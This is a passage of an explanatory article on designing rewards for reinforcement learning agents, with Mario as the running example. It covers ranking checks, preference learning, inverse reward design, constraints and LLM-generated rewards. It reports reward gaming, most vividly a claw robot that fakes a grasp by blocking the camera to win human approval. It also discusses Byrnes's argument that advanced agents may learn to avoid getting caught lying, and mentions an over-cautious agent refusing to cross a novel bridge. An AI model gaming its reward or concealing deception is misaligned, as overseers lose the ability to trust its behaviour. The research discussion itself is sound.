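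Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over a whole training run and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The 68% is a harsh count, because a designer who will use only one algorithm doesn't need a reward that suits the other two.

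But the researchers found the same sensitivity in a test that involved no people. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them with a discount factor γ of 0.99, then again with γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated. A reward tuned by watching one agent may therefore fail when anything else about the training changes.

Watching the agent can still reveal problems the designer never thought to calculate. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in *Pokémon Red* that earned a reward for every screen that looked new. It left its first room quickly but then stayed in the starting town, where animated flowers, moving water and passers-by kept changing the screen. Its programmer raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent began exploring. For cases like this, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the run that contains the odd behaviour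 with the return of the same run without it. If the run with the odd behaviour earns more, the reward has a loophole.

### Scoring the match with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking check into a score. A person says which of two runs is better, for many pairs of runs, and the designer counts how often the returns agree. With no ties, the score is

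(P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the reward orders as the person did, and Q the number it reverses. If 12 of 15 pairs agree, the score is 0.6. Adding a potential-based reward leaves the score unchanged under standard conditions, as it should.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw the returns for each of 15 pairs of runs, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people, the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The score saved little work, since people who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

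A reward can also score high while getting the most important pair wrong. Suppose a Mario reward with F = 10 orders every pair correctly except one of ten, the pair that compares finishing with collecting coins until time runs out. The reward scores 0.8, but an agent that maximises it never finishes. The designer has to make sure that the list includes behaviours that could earn more reward than succeeding, and check which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

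### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

A designer who can't write a good reward can instead demonstrate the task for the agent to copy. OpenAI suggested this for CoastRunners because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would try to finish it too.

When an agent trained to copy demonstrations fails, the usual cause is that small errors add up. An agent that departs from the demonstrations on 1% of steps will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. It may then reach a situation no demonstrator encountered, where it has nothing to copy and so makes more errors. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run.

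The agent can instead use demonstrations to infer what the person was trying to achieve. Tom Murphy's program did a simple version of this. It could not distinguish the values he cared about from the others that rose as he played, and its trouble on the ledge in World 1-2 shows the risk.

Comparisons ask less of people, who only have to recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained a neural network to predict rewards from people's choices between pairs of short clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, it assumes that people choose the first with probability

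e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted totals are 3 and 1, for example, the first clip has an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the actual choices as likely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns from those rewards, and the program selects new pairs for comparison where its predictions are least certain.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers had spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

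In the same account, a robot was supposed to grasp an object with its claw, and people judged it from video. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The robot had found a real way of earning approval, so more foresight would not have helped it. Its learned reward was misspecified, as a written one can be, but nobody could find the mistake by reading it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackable rewards, therefore suggests treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as goals to maximise.

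### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep the written reward but have the agent trust it less. Designers usually have certain situations in mind, and check that the reward works there. The agent should therefore ask which goals would have led a sensible designer to write this reward for those situations. By the rules of probability,

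P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal) × P(goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal scores well if the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original situations also serves that goal.

Suppose a designer rewards Mario with 1 per coin after testing on levels where all the coins lie on the way to the flag. Either goal, coins or flag, would explain that choice. The agent then meets the level with the patch of coins and the clock:

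| Plan | Value if coins are the goal | Value if the flag is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Coins until time runs out | 20 | 0 |
| Eight coins, then the flag | 8 | 20 |

An agent that took the reward literally would stay at the patch, but one that compared the worst outcomes, 0 at the patch and 8 at the flag, would head for the flag. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes this worst-case rule and others, such as avoiding situations whose reward is very uncertain.

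Booth and colleagues' experiment supports the assumption behind the method, because many of the participants' rewards were good evidence about the goal in easy layouts but not in hard ones. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% still worked when the food and water were in opposite corners.

However, caution can stop the agent from making progress. If a new level contains a kind of bridge that the training levels didn't have, the agent may refuse to cross because stepping on it could be harmful under some of the candidate goals. The agent also can't infer a goal that isn't among its candidates. If it considers only coins, enemies and the flag, it will never learn that the designer cares about speed.

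### Priorities and limits in place of a weighted sum

Most rewards are weighted sums of several quantities, so enough of one can always outweigh another. A designer can prevent this by giving the flag strict priority, so that the agent compares plans by their chance of reaching it and counts coins only to break ties.

However, exact ties are rare once chance is involved. If finishing comes strictly before coins, and each coin lowers Mario's chance of finishing by even a thousandth of a percentage point, he never takes one. Similarly, a car that puts avoiding crashes strictly first will stay parked, because every drive carries some risk.

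A limit is more flexible. The designer might ask for as many coins as possible, provided that Mario reaches the flag in at least 95% of runs. Many algorithms handle this by raising the flag reward when Mario misses the flag too often and lowering it when he reaches it more often than required. In the invented level, the flag reward would settle at 12.

No fixed reward for reaching the flag has the same effect as a limit of 5% on runs that miss it. If the reward is below 12, the best policy never finishes the level, and if it is above 12, the best policy always finishes. At exactly 12, every mixture of the two is equally good. However, the best policy under the limit deliberately misses the flag in 5% of runs, which raises the average number of coins from 8 to 8.6. The designer may have meant to allow only accidental failures.

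Designers can also train with several separate rewards and decide later how to combine them. Knox and colleagues point out that this suits driving, where changing fuel prices would soon make a fixed weight for fuel out of date. Someone still has to choose the weights before the car sets off, and the ranking checks apply to that choice too.

### When language models write the reward

Language models can now write the code for a reward from a description of the game. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined how such rewards go wrong, mostly in small grid games where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one recurring fault, the code gave so much reward for intermediate steps that the agent could collect it without reaching the goal. In the other, the code misread information from the game and so rewarded the wrong thing.

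The researchers debug the reward instead of relying on a first draft. An agent trains on the draft for 500 runs, and a program looks for warning signs, such as a high average reward when fewer than a fifth of the runs succeed. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then gets its old reward code, the results and a description of the likely fault, and can rewrite the code up to three times.

In a game called KeyCorridor, the success rate was 31.2% with first-draft rewards and 86.7% with repaired ones. In a larger key-and-door game, agents succeeded in 2.3% of runs without any added reward and in 97.6% with a repaired one. But in a game about crossing a gap in lava, agents did best with no added reward (64.4%). First-draft rewards lowered the rate to 38.2%, and repairing them raised it only to 54.4%.

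It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from diagnosing the particular fault. Giving the model a fixed list of common mistakes, regardless of what had gone wrong, achieved much of the same gain. When the researchers also put such a list in the first prompt and tested three models on two games, none of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from repair. Asking for several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive. The method failed outright on simulated running robots, because their task has no clear point of success and the program classified good rewards as faulty.

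### Can one number express a goal?

All these methods, except separate priorities and limits, give the agent a single number to maximise. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, defended the strongest form of this idea. It proposed that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough world would have to develop perception, language, social skills and the other abilities that make up intelligence, because each helps it earn more reward.

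Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that people usually want several conflicting things. An agent that keeps these separate, instead of learning a fixed compromise from a single number, can adapt when someone's priorities change. They also thought that maximising a single number made harmful extremes more likely.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and his co-authors were mainly asking what could make an agent capable. The boat in CoastRunners shows that an agent can become very capable at the wrong thing. Vamplew questions whether a number can represent what people want.

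David Abel and colleagues gave that second question a formal answer in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and proved that some tasks have no such reward. A small example shows why. Mario passes two screens and can run or jump on each. The designer is happy with either style, but wants him to use the same one throughout. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for running on each screen, and j₁ and j₂ the rewards for jumping. Then

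(r₁ + r₂) + (j₁ + j₂) = (r₁ + j₂) + (j₁ + r₂)

The left side adds up the two consistent runs, and the right side adds up the two mixed ones. Because the totals are equal, the consistent runs can't both earn more than both mixed runs, whatever the four numbers are.

This limit disappears if the agent's description of the situation includes what Mario did on the previous screen, because the reward can then penalise a change of style. Strict priorities are harder to handle. The risk check above relied on continuity, the assumption in utility theory that some chance of success always makes a gamble exactly as good as a safe option. A strict priority for the flag violates this assumption because no gamble that might miss the flag is as good as certainly reaching it, so no reward in ordinary numbers can represent the preference.

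Few designers want a priority that strict, however. Most would accept a tiny extra risk for a large enough benefit. A single number can express that trade-off, so the practical obstacle is usually that they haven't decided how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) collects five ways of thinking about rewards, drawn largely from human social drives. Nearly all rewards in the literature depend only on visible behaviour and its results. Byrnes argues that a learner therefore cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects sufficiently advanced agents to learn to avoid getting caught. The claw that exploited its camera angle is a mild example of this problem.

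People also get rewards from their own thoughts. Someone who does a good deed in private may feel proud just by imagining what a friend would think. Byrnes suggests that rewards for future AI systems might likewise depend on what those systems are thinking, although he has no finished design. His argument assumes advanced systems that work somewhat like a human brain, and it has little bearing on an agent that can't deceive anyone, such as one learning to play Mario.

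### A procedure for a platform game

There are no established best practices for designing rewards, as Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, tells his audience. He does sketch a sequence of steps, which the other findings here help to fill in:

1. List some complete runs in order of preference. Include the tempting failures, such as collecting coins until time runs out or dying just before the flag.
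2. Write the simplest reward that measures the outcome. If coins don't matter, leave them out.
3. Calculate the return of each run without discounting, since a level has a definite end, and change the numbers until the order is right.
4. Decide what chance of missing the flag would be acceptable for a few extra coins, and check that the reward agrees.
5. Look for anything the agent can collect repeatedly, and calculate what a full run of doing so would earn.
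6. Add hints only if the agent can't learn without them. Keep them separate from the main reward, use a potential, and plot both returns during training. If the return with hints rises while the other falls, the hints are doing harm.
7. Check what the software does to the numbers. The gym-super-mario-bros package limits each step's reward to 15, so a flag reward of 800 added before that limit would count as 15. Then repeat step 3 with the discount factor used in training.
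8. Train with more than one algorithm, on levels that differ in layout and in where the flag stands, and watch recordings of the runs. When the agent does something odd, compare its return with that of a run the designer would have preferred. If the odd run earned more, go back to step 2. If it earned less, leave the reward alone and work on the agent's exploration or horizon.
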